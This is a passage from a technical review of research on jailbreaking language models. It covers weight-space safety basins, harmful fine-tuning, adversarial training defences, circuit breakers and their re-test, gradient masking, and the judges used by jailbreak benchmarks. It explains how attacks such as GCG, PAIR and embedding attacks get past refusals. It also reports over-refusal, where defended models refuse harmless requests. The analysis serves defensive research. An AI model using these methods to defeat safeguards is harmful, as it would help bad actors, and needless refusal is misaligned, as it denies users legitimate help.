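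The stated noise level is doubtful because the same model lost all its coding ability at 0.006, and the description of the test gives a range ending at 0.003. The test also covers only random directions.

The other maps followed chosen directions. The paper rescaled each direction to the length of the random noise so that the curves could be compared.

| Direction for Qwen2.5-7B | How the paper chose it | Effect on refusals |
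|---|---|---|
| Random | Noise on every weight | Flat floor, then collapse |
| Worst case | Gradient steps that increase the loss | Collapse at the shortest distance plotted |
| Benign fine-tuning | Towards the developer's own long-context version | Similar to random noise |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | One pass through Alpaca, a general instruction dataset | Narrower floor |
| Harmful fine-tuning | Ten training steps on AdvBench | Rapid collapse, with other abilities intact |

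The cliff in the worst direction appeared on all three models. Its exact position is unknown because the loss had already reached its maximum at the first step.

How far the weights move is therefore a poor guide to danger on its own. Adding noise of 0.003 to each of 7 billion weights moves them a total distance of about 251, compared with 3.14 for a training run on Alpaca and 0.071 for the ten-step harmful run. The paper describes both training runs as inside the basin, but it measured the basin's width in random directions, and the harmful run did not move in a random direction.

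Another experiment compared two directions in weight space, one derived from secure code and the other from code with hidden vulnerabilities. General knowledge stayed intact over a similarly wide range of weight changes in both directions, but refusals stayed intact over a much narrower range in the insecure direction. The paper offers this as an explanation of emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task such as writing insecure code makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions.

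### Does the pass/fail score create the floor?

A pass/fail score can stay flat while the model's probability of refusing changes. If noise lowers the log-odds of a refusal from 5 to 1, the probability of refusing falls from 0.993 to 0.73, and the loss on the refusal rises from 0.007 to 0.31. A model that always picks the most likely token still refuses every time, so its safety score does not change. When the paper scored Qwen2.5-7B by likelihood instead, the floor disappeared and the surface became smooth.

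The paper replies that thresholding is only part of the explanation. In its test, the original model and nine noisy copies answered the same harmful request, always picking the most likely token. All ten refused, but in different words, so the noise had changed which tokens were most likely without changing the meaning of the answer.

This shows that the model does not just repeat the same text throughout the floor. However, every refusal the paper prints starts with "I'm sorry, but" and differs only later. Thresholding would also produce this pattern if the model strongly favoured that opening and had several nearly equal ways to continue.

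The flat floor matches what ordinary users experience, since they see the model's answers and not its probabilities. An attacker's chance of success depends on the margin by which the model favors refusing. A model whose log-odds of refusing have dropped from 5 to 1 is much easier to push into compliance, although both versions are on the same flat floor.

### From a change of weights to a change of input

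*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape* also argues that the cliff in weight space explains jailbreaks. The argument uses the embedding table W. If x is the one-hot vector for a token, its embedding is Wx. Changing the table by D turns the embedding into

(W + D)x = Wx + Dx

Leaving the table unchanged and changing the input by some e for which We = Dx gives the same vector. Such an e exists whenever combinations of token embeddings can produce every possible vector, which the paper assumes is true of current models. Every harmful change to the embedding table therefore has a matching change to the input. Petzka and colleagues' identity between features and weights works the same way at a later layer.

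The matching input need not be text. Take a model with two-dimensional embeddings and two tokens, at (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the harmful change moves the first token to (1.3, −0.2), the matching input is 1.3 times the first token's original embedding minus 0.2 times the second's. No text corresponds to this vector, and it isn't a mixture of the kind that relaxations use, because one coefficient is negative. The argument thus predicts embedding attacks, which do work. It does not show whether any text is close enough to the matching vector, which is the projection problem again.

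It also requires the embedding table itself to be fragile. The paper's worst-case maps varied all the weights, so the cliff could come entirely from later layers. Maps that vary only the embedding table would settle this.

### The smoothing bound

The paper's guarantee applies to a smoothed model, which adds fresh noise to its weights before use. Let p be the average benchmark score of the noisy copies, σ the noise level and D the distance that fine-tuning moves the weights. The average score after fine-tuning is then at least

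Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The noisy copies before and after fine-tuning form two clouds around different centres. If D is small compared with σ, the clouds largely overlap, so their average scores cannot differ much. This holds for any network and any direction of movement, including the worst, provided that the score lies between 0 and 1.

For p = 0.9 and σ = 0.003, the values in the paper's example, the guarantee falls as follows:

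| Distance moved | Guaranteed average score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.001 | 0.83 |
| 0.0038 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.071 (ten harmful steps) | Practically 0 |

The paper gives 0.01 as the edge of the guaranteed region, but with these values the bound guarantees almost nothing at that distance. None of the listed fine-tuning runs falls within 0.01. The paper acknowledges this and notes that the bound covers the worst direction, which ordinary fine-tuning doesn't follow.

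The guarantee also applies to an average over noisy copies. To cover a single copy, the paper adds a theorem that requires the score to change at a limited rate as the weights change. A pass/fail score doesn't meet this requirement because it jumps between two values.

A version of the bound for inputs treats replacing a token as a change to the embedding table, with D equal to the distance between the two tokens' embeddings. At the same settings, the guarantee drops to 0.50 once the embeddings are 0.0038 apart. Typical embeddings in the Llama-based model that Zhang and colleagues attacked have a length of about 1.3, so unrelated tokens are hundreds of times too far apart. The paper reports that some near-duplicates, such as a word with and without a leading space, are close together, but that only a small fraction of substitutions are close enough. It presents the result as geometric intuition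 and excludes attacks that greatly change the number of tokens. The bound therefore gives no useful guarantee against GCG suffixes.

### How fine-tuning finds the narrow directions

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, measured how far a model's weights can move in two directions before the model becomes unsafe. The alignment direction is the difference between the aligned model's weights and those of its base version. The harmful direction comes from fine-tuning on harmful data.

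| Model | Tolerated distance, alignment direction | Tolerated distance, harmful direction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.1287 | 0.0099 |
| Qwen-2 | 0.6594 | 0.0149 |
| Gemma-2 | 0.3069 | 0.0046 |

They call the safety basin narrow because the ratios range from 13 to 67. They also report that harmful directions are almost at right angles to the alignment direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0006, and they attribute the danger to movement at right angles. But their random directions were also nearly at right angles to it, with a cosine of 0.0085, and Peng and colleagues found random directions to be safe. Being at right angles to the alignment direction therefore can't be what makes an update harmful.

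The AsFT method adds a penalty to the fine-tuning loss for the part of the update at right angles to the alignment direction. When Llama-2 was fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful, AsFT cut its rate of harmful outputs from 17.6% to 4.0% with no loss of accuracy on the task. If the alignment direction is a single vector, as in the maps, the penalty applies to almost every direction in which the weights can move. The benefit may therefore come mostly from keeping the weights close to where they started. The natural control would be a plain penalty on the size of the update.

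In *HarmRLVR*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared maps after two kinds of harmful training. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate written answers, shrank the safe region, while reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for its own harmful answers, nearly eliminated it. Yet reinforcement learning changed the model's output distribution less. On harmful prompts, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model was 0.03 after reinforcement learning and 0.18 after supervised fine-tuning.

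The low figure is probably an average per token. A model that goes from complying 1% of the time to 99% must have a total divergence of at least 4.5 nats, which averages 0.03 nats per token over 150 tokens. Most of the change could then be in the few tokens that determine whether the model refuses or complies, so a small average shift in outputs is not evidence that the model is still safe.

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines why training on harmless data would push a model in a dangerous direction. It starts from the Fisher information matrix F, which describes how strongly small weight changes affect the model's output distribution. If the model already behaves exactly as its safety training intended, a small weight change d reduces safety by about ½dᵀFd. For a random step, as with the Hessian, the reduction depends on the average curvature,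 which is tr(F) divided by the number of weights.

Suppose a model with 7 billion weights is equally sensitive in ten directions and flat in all others. On average, a random step then does one 700-millionth as much damage as a step of the same length along one of the ten. The landscape can therefore look flat under random noise and still be steep in the worst direction.

Fine-tuning on an unrelated task may start out avoiding the sensitive directions, but its path bends. After a short time t, gradient descent has moved the weights by approximately

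−tg + ½t²Hg

where g is the gradient of the fine-tuning loss and H its Hessian. If g has no component in the sensitive directions but Hg does, the model drifts into them in proportion to t². The damage grows with the square of that drift, so it is proportional to t⁴. Doubling the training time multiplies it by 16, which would make a smooth decline look like a sudden failure.

Springer and colleagues call this loss of safety structurally inevitable, but that depends on Hg having such a component, which they found would take too much computing power to calculate. They tested other parts of the theory and found that the Fisher matrix was indeed concentrated in few directions. Under full fine-tuning, a score for how much the final weight change overlapped with these directions separated harmful from harmless datasets, with one exception among seven. The score did not track harm for LoRA, which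 trains small added matrices instead of all the weights.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, measured how curvature changes when a model gains and then loses its refusals. They trained Llama-3.1-8B further on 10,000 refusals, and the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix fell roughly a hundredfold in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless Alpaca examples then raised it 11.2-fold in part of the last layer, while fine-tuning on a science quiz raised it 1.2-fold.

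The model's confidence in its refusals can explain much of the initial flattening. This version of the Fisher matrix is built from squared gradients of the refusal's log-probability. In a two-token model, these scale with (1 − p)², where p is the probability of a refusal, so raising p from 0.90 to 0.99 cuts the curvature by a factor of 100. Guo and colleagues also took their test prompts from the refusal training set, where confidence should be highest. Confidence alone does not explain why curvature rose again in the last layers while it kept falling in the middle ones.

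The flattening did not keep the model safe. The table shows attack success rates (%) on plain harmful requests. ASAM is an optimiser that seeks flat regions.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Before | 100 examples: ordinary | 100: LoRA | 100: ASAM | 5,000 examples: ordinary | 5,000: LoRA | 5,000: ASAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 6.2 | 75.4 | 2.4 | 63.3 | 71.2 | 44.8 | 68.5 |
| With 256 more safety examples | 0 | 85.7 | 24.5 | 77.6 | 74.8 | 58.8 | 67.3 |
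| With 10,000 more refusals | 0 | 59.6 | 11.0 | 42.1 | 67.6 | 31.2 | 49.4 |

Seeking flatness helped, but far less than LoRA did, and LoRA's protection weakened with more data. At first, no attacks succeeded against the model trained with 256 additional safety examples, but after 100 examples it was less safe than the model as released.

Guo and colleagues argue that the model still recognises harmful requests after fine-tuning, which disrupts only the last step, where recognition becomes refusal. Copying the final layer's activation from the safe model into the damaged one restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing. This is weak evidence for their claim, because that activation almost completely determines the next token, so copying it would restore most of the preference whatever caused the damage.

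The recovery experiments are more convincing. After the 100-example runs, training on ten safety examples brought the success rate back to zero. Starting the answer with a refusal phrase also lowered the success rate without further training, from 59.6% to 2.1% on the model trained on 10,000 refusals and from 85.7% to 34.9% on the model trained on 256 examples. Harmless fine-tuning had mostly changed how the answer begins, which is also what GCG's target loss measures.

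## Training models to withstand attacks

Harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, but developers can also use further training to strengthen them. In adversarial training, they attack the model while training it and teach it to give the right answer anyway. The usual formulation comes from work on image classifiers:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in T(x) of loss(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

The inner step searches a set of allowed changes, T(x), for the change δ that most raises the loss on the correct answer y. The outer step adjusts the weights θ to lower that loss, averaged over the training examples.

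For a language model, each example has a harmful request x, a refusal y and a harmful reply ŷ. The inner step lowers the attacker's target loss, −log p(ŷ | x + δ). The outer step then lowers

−log p(y | x + δ) + log p(ŷ | x + δ) − log p(u | v)

where v is an ordinary prompt and u a good answer to it. The first term makes the refusal more likely under attack, the second makes the harmful reply less likely, and the third keeps the model useful. The second term has no lower limit, because a probability can always get closer to zero. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, found that it tended to dominate training and that the resulting models stopped answering harmless requests, so they capped it.

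The inner step has to run throughout training, since an attack on earlier weights may fail on the current ones. Token search therefore requires a lot of compute. R2D2, an earlier method, ran five steps of GCG per example, which takes 2,570 forward and backward passes, while ten steps of an embedding attack take 20 passes.

### Training inside a small ball

Xhonneux and colleagues therefore used embedding attacks, in which the attacker can move each token's vector by at most ε. They set ε to between 5% and 30% of the average embedding length, depending on the model and method. Two unrelated embeddings of equal length are about 1.4 lengths apart if they lie at right angles, so the attacker can't move one token's vector far enough to reach another's, except perhaps that of a near-duplicate. As a result, the model trains on almost no attack that anyone could type.

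Their first method, CAT, uses the three-term loss above. The second, CAPO, doesn't need ordinary conversations for training. It trains the model until its log-odds of refusing under attack are a fixed amount higher than the original model's log-odds without an attack.

The table shows attack success rates, in per cent, on 40 HarmBench requests before and after training. AutoDAN is a genetic search that evolves readable jailbreak prompts. The last column shows how many harmless requests the model answered, out of 40 phrased as commands like those in HarmBench.

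| Model and method | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Harmless commands answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, CAT | 25 → 5 | 12.5 → 2.5 | 40 → 40 | 97.5 → 65 |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAPO | 25 → 0 | 12.5 → 0 | 40 → 0 | 97.5 → 90 |
| Gemma-2B, CAT | 70 → 5 | 12.5 → 5 | 27.5 → 15 | 100 → 100 |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 87.5 → 17.5 | 65 → 0 | 90 → 77.5 | 100 → 100 |
| Llama-2-7B, CAT | 42.5 → 5 | 10 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 97.5 → 95 |

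Training on vectors clearly helped against GCG suffixes. The same fine-tuning without attacks changed GCG's success by at most 2.5 points, or one request, so the protection came from the attacks. CAT gave much less protection against PAIR, which rewrites the whole request. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) seeks a theoretical explanation for why protection carries over from vectors to text. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a related result that the suffix length a model can withstand grows with the square of the suffix length used in training.

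How much usefulness a model loses depends on the measure. Mistral's MMLU score fell only from 54.3 to 50.7, but its score on MT-Bench, which grades conversations out of 10, fell from 6.74 to 5.81. The model trained with R2D2 did worse on harmless commands, answering only 42.5% of them. It had partly learned to refuse requests with the same grammar as those in its training, so it refused a command to tell a story but answered a dangerous question that began with "Could you please".

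Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between the loss an embedding attack reaches during training and the loss GCG reaches afterwards. They suggest that the embedding attack, which takes less compute, could replace GCG in evaluations. But the reported p-value of 0.0075 matches a correlation of that size computed from only four data points. Some of their model variants were also highly robust but not useful at all, so a high attack loss can mean that the model is broken.

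Without the limit ε, the embedding attack still brought the target loss close to zero on every trained model. Training meant that attacks had to move the input further, but it did not eliminate them, as Walter and colleagues also found with adversarially trained image networks.

### Adding rewritten requests

*MIXAT* (2025) addresses the weakness against rewriting. Its method, MixAT, first rewrites the harmful request using one of 40 persuasion strategies and then runs an embedding attack around the rewritten version. The set of allowed attacks becomes

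{x′ + δ : x′ is a rewriting of x, and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε}

so there are now many small balls, each centred on a text that is already a plausible jailbreak. Half of the training batches use rewritten requests and half use the originals.

The paper counts a request as broken if the model complies when asked directly or under any of six kinds of attack. It measures over-refusal with XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests. All figures are percentages.

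| Model | Broken: original | Broken: CAT | Broken: MixAT | XSTest answered: original | XSTest answered: CAT | XSTest answered: MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 100 | 67.5 | 15 | 98.8 | 50.0 | 74.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 90 | 82.5 | 25 | 98.0 | 48.4 | 40.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100 | 92.5 | 15 | 99.2 | 52.4 | 40.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100 | 82.5 | 7.5 | 98.8 | 42.0 | 47.2 |

The paper's text gives 12.5% instead of 15% for Zephyr. The improvement over CAT is much too large to be noise, though each rate comes from only 40 requests. Three broken requests out of 40 are compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 20%.

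Three of the four MixAT models refused more than half of the harmless XSTest requests, while MMLU scores fell by no more than about two points. Reporting only multiple-choice accuracy can therefore hide most of the harm a defence does to a model's usefulness. Some of MixAT's robustness may come from a general tendency to refuse, but probably not all of it, because CAT refused about as often on three of the models and was far easier to break.

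Each kind of training protected best against attacks like those used in it. On Llama-3, CAT cut GCG's success rate from 47.5% to 7.5% but left PAIR's at 70%. Training only on rewritten text cut PAIR's to 22.5% but left GCG's at 52.5%. MixAT cut PAIR's to 2.5% and GCG's to 22.5%. Adding GCG suffixes to a tenth of the training examples cut GCG's to 2.5%, but made training take about eight times as long.

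Generating fresh attacks during training also made the models more robust. When the researchers instead generated all the attacks in advance on the original model, attacks on Llama-3 succeeded on 52.5% of requests, up from 25%. In another experiment, they multiplied the weight change from training by factors between 0 and 1.5, which traces a line through weight space like those in the safety-basin maps. Attacks succeeded less often as the factor grew, but above 1 the models increasingly refused harmless requests.

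Xhonneux and colleagues calculated that their methods needed at least 299 times fewer passes than R2D2, but the saving in practice was smaller. *MIXAT* estimates that training Zephyr-7B cost $192 with R2D2, $20 with CAT and $11 with MixAT, so continuous attacks made training roughly ten times cheaper.

### Circuit breakers and their re-test

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, tried to avoid training against attacks at all. They changed the internal activations from which a model writes harmful text. If a is the original model's activation on harmful text and a′ the new model's, training lowers

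max(0, cos(a, a′))

until the two are at right angles. A second term keeps activations on ordinary text where they were. A model with circuit breakers often produces nonsense when it starts to write something harmful.

On Llama-3-8B, GCG's success rate fell from 44.5% to 2.5%, and the MT-Bench score barely changed. The success rate of an embedding attack with no distance limit fell from 80.4% to 9.6% on the same model, and from 92.1% to 15.7% on Mistral.

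The embedding result should have raised suspicion, since an attacker who can set the input vectors freely has enormous control over the output. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, repeated the test with three changes, none of which they tuned:

1. They replaced plain gradient descent, which had been very sensitive to its step size, with steps that use only the sign of each slope.
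2. They started from the vectors of a meaningful instruction instead of a row of "x" tokens.
3. They generated an answer every five steps, 20 in all, and counted the attack as a success if any of them was harmful.

The first two changes raised the success rate to 57.2% on Mistral and 51.7% on Llama-3. With the third, it was 100% on both.

The last jump is partly due to repeated tries. If one answer in five were harmful, 20 independent answers would include at least one harmful answer 99% of the time. The higher figure is the relevant one because an attacker with the model's weights can try repeatedly. The second change replaced the old starting point, from which the models produced the target opening correctly and then continued with rows of "x". The optimisation had succeeded, but the original test recorded a failure of the target loss as robustness.

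These results refute the claim about embedding attacks, but they don't show that circuit breakers are useless against text attacks, because most successful vectors have no working text counterpart. Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, found that circuit breakers reduced the success of PEZ, a token attack, from 57.1% to 22.2% on Gemma-2-9B. They also question the use of angles, having built models in which very different behaviours had activations with a cosine similarity above 0.99, and others in which identical behaviours had a cosine similarity near 0 or −1. Moving an activation to a right angle from its original direction therefore doesn't guarantee that the behaviour has gone.

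### How to recognise gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a defence makes gradients misleading or useless to an attacker but leaves the vulnerable inputs in place. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes a simple case in classifiers that read voting ballots. The models were so confident that limited numerical precision turned their gradients into zeros. In 32-bit arithmetic, a probability p rounds to exactly 1 once its log-odds exceed about 17, so the slope of the loss on the correct label, which is proportional to 1 − p, becomes zero. The attack worked again with a modified loss.

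The target loss in a jailbreak is steepest with respect to the output scores when the model is confidently refusing, so confidence does not mask the gradient in the same way. Masking in a language model must have other causes, such as random edits to the prompt, layers that barely respond to small input changes, or rounded arithmetic.

*Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) discusses rounding in quantised models, which store their numbers at low precision to save memory. Rounding turns a smooth slope into a staircase, which has zero slope almost everywhere even if it climbs overall. An attacker can work around this by optimising on a full-precision copy of the model and transferring the result to the quantised one.

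These cases suggest five checks on a defence:

| Check | Result that suggests masking | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect the gradients | They are zero or erratic | Ballot classifiers |
| Allow larger changes to the input | Success does not rise steadily | One of the ballot classifiers |
| Remove all limits in embedding space | The attack still fails | Circuit breakers, original test |
| Change the optimiser or starting point | Success jumps | Circuit breakers, re-test |
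| Transfer attacks from an undefended copy, or search without gradients | They beat the gradient attack | Walter and colleagues' rescaled image networks |

CAT passes the third check because the unlimited attack reached a loss of zero. Passing only means that the attack used to measure robustness was working properly. A model that passes can still be unsafe, as PAIR's 77.5% success rate on Mistral shows.

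### Aligning instructions, and the trouble with distance

Easley and Farquhar's defence, LIRA, changes how a model represents a harmful instruction. Each training pair contains a request that the model refuses and the same kind of request with a jailbreak added. They train the model to respond to the jailbreak version as the original model responds to the plain one. They also block weight updates that come from the reply's token positions, so training has to change how the model represents the instruction.

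A stronger version, AdLIRA, uses part of the network as the attacker. It trains the first third of the layers to bring back the harmful reply and the middle third to prevent it, alternating between the two. The attacker's weight change can be any size, but the same change must work across many requests without spoiling the replies to harmless ones.

AdLIRA lowered the success rate of an embedding attack from 95.3% to 49.2% on Gemma-2-9B and from 93.8% to 28.1% on Llama-3.1-8B. It also lowered the success rate of the PEZ attack on Gemma from 57.1% to 1.5%, even with 60 adversarial tokens and ten tries per request. Neither AdLIRA model refused any of the harmless test requests.

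These embedding attacks were weaker than the ones in the circuit-breaker re-test because Easley and Farquhar limited them in two ways. They varied the share of embedding dimensions the attacker controlled, from 1/32 to all of them. They also set every gradient coordinate below a small threshold to zero, even in the "full control" results above. They call this threshold essential because without it, embedding attacks almost always succeeded against every defence, including theirs.

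Limiting the dimensions probably restricts the attacker less than it seems to. On Gemma-2-9B, 1/32 of the dimensions is 112 numbers per token, or 2,240 for a 20-token request. At Fort's rate of 16 to 25 dimensions per output token, that is enough to control at least 90 output tokens, and the attack needed to control only 16 tokens. Fort's models were much smaller, but the estimate is consistent with the finding that undefended models remained vulnerable at this setting.

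The gradient threshold is a bigger problem for interpreting the results. An attack that ignores small slopes will fail on any model with small slopes, whether or not harmful points lie nearby, so a model can pass this test through gradient masking. The threshold applies to a slope, which measures the change in loss per unit of distance, so it cannot be compared with a distance. Easley and Farquhar nevertheless describe it as a minimum step size and note that it is far smaller than the typical gap between tokens. PEZ also follows gradients, and the researchers left out rewriting attacks. We think AdLIRA made harmful replies harder to find by gradient descent, but measuring how much of the vulnerability it removed requires a search without gradients.

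They chose these unusual limits because distance looked uninformative. They found that successful unlimited attacks hardly changed the lengths of the original embeddings and had a cosine similarity to them very close to 1. If the same is true of defended models, a successful attack is very close to the original request in every model, so the distance to it can't be used to rank the models.

But a cosine near 1 is a coarse measure of how far an attack moves a vector. If the vector's length is unchanged, a cosine of 0.999 means it has moved by 4.5% of its length, and a cosine of 0.99 means 14%. An attack that moves it 4.5% would fall inside CAT's smallest training ball, and one that moves it 14% would fall well outside. Reporting the distances would show whether a defence forces attacks to move the vector farther.

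Even an accurate measure of the safe radius in embedding space, meaning how far a prompt's embeddings can move without jailbreaking the model, would matter mainly for attackers who can edit the vectors directly. Someone who types the prompt can swap in a distant token as easily as a nearby one, so a model with a large safe radius can still be easy to jailbreak through text.

### Traps for suffix searches

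Snare interferes with the search directly. Du and colleagues chose 100 rare tokens or short token sequences as traps. During fine-tuning, they took random suffixes S, replaced one token in each with a trap to get S′, and added four losses that favour:

- a lower target loss for S′ than for S;
- a better gradient score for the best trap than for any ordinary token;
- a target loss for S′ that stays above a fixed floor;
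- a harmless non-refusal after S′ in preference to the harmful reply.

The first two should draw a search towards the traps, and the second does so by changing the scores that GCG uses for its shortlist. The other two should make the traps useless to the attacker. The harmless non-refusal also produces a false success in attacks that stop as soon as the model no longer refuses.

Du and colleagues ran five suffix attacks on 100 requests against each of three models. The average success rate was 53% without a defence and 8.3% with Snare. Their headline figure of 1% leaves out jailbreaks whose suffixes contained enough traps to be traceable. GJO, the attack with a loosened target, still obtained harmful answers on 30% of requests, and all of these jailbreaks were traceable. Tracing prevents harm only if the operator blocks flagged prompts. If every harmful answer counts, Snare did about as well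 as *Gradient Cuff* (10%) and worse than the best separate safety filters (at most 1%). However, it adds almost no computation when the model is running.

The adaptive tests used only GCG on Qwen2.5-7B. The attackers avoided some or all of the traps, added a penalty for using them, or ran for up to 4,000 steps, but never succeeded. Even without Snare, though, GCG had succeeded on only 28% of requests to this model, while a random search called JSAA had succeeded on 94%. A version of GJO or JSAA that avoids the traps would be a much harder test. Du and colleagues also didn't try an embedding attack, so the third check for masking is missing.

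It is also unclear how much the traps contribute. Only 20% of the final GCG prompts contained a trap, and GCG still failed every time when the researchers removed both losses that attract the search. Their plot of a rugged loss surface doesn't resolve this, because it shows one representative search on a two-dimensional projection with interpolated losses.

Other results suggest that Snare does more than mask gradients, because it also weakened two attacks that don't use gradients. It reduced PAIR's average success from 17% to 6%, and that of DrAttack, which splits a request into innocent-looking parts, from 41% to 8%. Protection was weaker on Qwen, where PAIR's success fell only from 14% to 10% and DrAttack still succeeded on 21% of requests. Suffixes optimised on the undefended models also failed on the defended ones. This is weak evidence against gradient masking, because Peng and colleagues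 found that even random changes to the weights can stop existing suffixes from working. A more convincing test would start from the original suffixes and continue the search on the defended model.

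## Benchmarks and evaluations of whole models

The success rates for Snare and the other trained defences are hard to compare because they come from different requests, judges and attack budgets. Standard benchmarks fix some of these choices. They measure whether attacks succeed on a model but not the shape of its loss, and relating the two requires knowing what is counted in a success rate.

### Three collections of requests

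Zou and colleagues released AdvBench together with GCG in 2023. It has about 500 harmful instructions, each paired with the start of a compliant response that the attack tries to elicit, and about 500 harmful strings for testing whether an attack can make a model output exact text. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, built a larger and more varied collection, partly because many older requests asked for things that are easy to find. One of them spent ten minutes with a search engine and found answers to half of 20 random AdvBench requests. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, chose a smaller set and paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic.

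| | AdvBench | HarmBench | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | About 500 | 510 | 100 |
| Contents | Short instructions | 200 standard requests, 100 for copyrighted text, 100 with a supporting document, 110 with an image | Ten categories of misuse; 55 new requests, 27 from HarmBench and a related competition, 18 from AdvBench |
| Harmless requests | None | None | 100 |
| Length of answer judged | Not fixed | 512 tokens | 150 tokens by default |
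| Usual judge | Search for refusal phrases | Fine-tuned Llama-2-13B | Llama-3-70B with a custom prompt |

Because the collections overlap, good results on all three are not three independent pieces of evidence. Llama-2 refused more than 60% of the harmless requests in JailbreakBench and Vicuna only 9%, so some of Llama-2's resistance to jailbreaks probably comes from a general tendency to refuse.

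### How far to trust a judge

Under HarmBench's rules, an attack succeeds if the model does what was asked or clearly tries to. Malicious code counts even if it has bugs, because the rules are meant to separate a model's willingness from its ability. *JailMeter* (2026) is stricter and requires the answer to satisfy the harmful request as fully as the model would satisfy a harmless one. HarmBench's rule is closer to what the target loss measures, since a compliant opening shows willingness at most.

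Chao and colleagues compared six judges with the majority vote of three experts on 300 responses. All figures are percentages.

| Judge | Agreement with experts | Harmless responses marked harmful | Harmful responses missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 56.0 | 64.2 | 9.1 |
| HarmBench classifier | 78.3 | 26.8 | 12.7 |
| Llama Guard | 72.0 | 9.0 | 60.9 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7 | 13.2 | 10.9 |
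| GPT-4 | 90.3 | 10.0 | 9.1 |
| Llama-3-70B | 90.7 | 11.6 | 5.5 |

These rates imply that 110 of the responses were harmful and 190 were harmless. The harmless responses include 100 examples from XSTest, whose innocent questions resemble harmful ones. A phrase search marks almost any answer to such a question as a jailbreak. But even if the search mislabelled all 100, it must also have mislabelled at least 22 of the other 90, or 24%. At that rate, an attack that works on 10% of requests would score about 31%. The HarmBench classifier also made many of its mistakes on the XSTest examples, so it may be more accurate on real attacks than the table suggests.

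Changing the judge can also reverse a ranking of models. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites an attack that succeeded on 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet according to a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% according to a ChatGPT judge. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) concludes from tests on small models that reported success can depend more on the judge than on the attack.

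More accurate judges exist, but they use more tokens. Xu and colleagues tested several judges on JailbreakBench's labelled responses. The success rate computed from the votes of three language-model agents differed from the human figure by 0.34 percentage points, compared with 8.33 for Llama Guard. The three-agent judge used 18 times as many tokens as Llama Guard. It also had an F1 score of 0.99, so few errors could have cancelled out to produce the close match in overall rates.

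### Tries, stopping rules and compute

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) distinguishes three quantities that papers call ASR:

- average ASR: the share of all tries that succeed;
- ASR at N: the share of requests for which at least one of N tries succeeds;
- ensemble ASR: the share of requests for which at least one of several attacks succeeds.

Suppose an attack succeeds on an average of 10% of tries, with 25 tries per request. If it always succeeds on a tenth of the requests and never on the rest, ASR at 25 is also 10%. If each try on every request has an independent 10% chance of success, ASR at 25 is 93%.

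The stopping rule has a similar effect. GCG evaluations usually judge only the response to the final suffix. Judging the intermediate suffixes as well can only raise the success rate, but it also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly marks one harmless response in 1,000, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success among 727 harmless responses is 52%.

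Mazeika and colleagues found that changing the number of tokens generated could shift phrase-based success rates by up to 30%, probably because a longer answer has more room for a refusal phrase. They measured a 31.8% success rate for GCG on Llama-2-7B, while Chao and colleagues measured 3%. Chao and colleagues attribute their lower GCG figures mainly to harder requests and a stricter judge.

Compute budgets are just as hard to match. In JailbreakBench, GCG used about 256,000 queries per request. A random search with a handwritten template succeeded on 90% of requests to Llama-2 with an average of 25 queries, but this count excludes the work of writing the template and finding a good starting suffix. Much of the attack's strength came from this starting point, as with functional homotopy.

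A success rate also needs a baseline, because some models answer some harmful requests without any attack. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) therefore measures the share of unsafe responses both to the original requests and to the same requests under attack.

### Predicting expensive attacks from cheap ones

Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, asked whether a quick test could replace a full set of attacks. They attacked 33 open models with 300 harmful requests, which they describe as AdvBench requests included in HarmBench. For each request they tried 727 prompts:

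| Attack | Prompts per request |
|---|---|
| GCG, including intermediate suffixes | 250 |
| AmpleGCG, a model that writes GCG-style suffixes | 200 |
| Handwritten jailbreaks | 112 |
| AutoDAN | 100 |
| BEAST | 40 |
| PAIR | 25 |

A request counted as broken if any of the 727 produced a response that both the HarmBench classifier and Llama Guard 3 marked as harmful. Requiring both to agree reduces false successes, but some may remain because there are so many chances for error.

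Beyer and colleagues place the models in the class below 10 billion parameters, but their list includes Mistral Nemo, with 12 billion, and Phi-4, with 14 billion. The models are also far from independent. The appendix lists 24 released models, many derived from Llama-3-8B or Mistral-7B, and 12 checkpoints that the researchers fine-tuned from Llama-3-8B themselves. (That makes 36, so the headline count seems to leave some out.)

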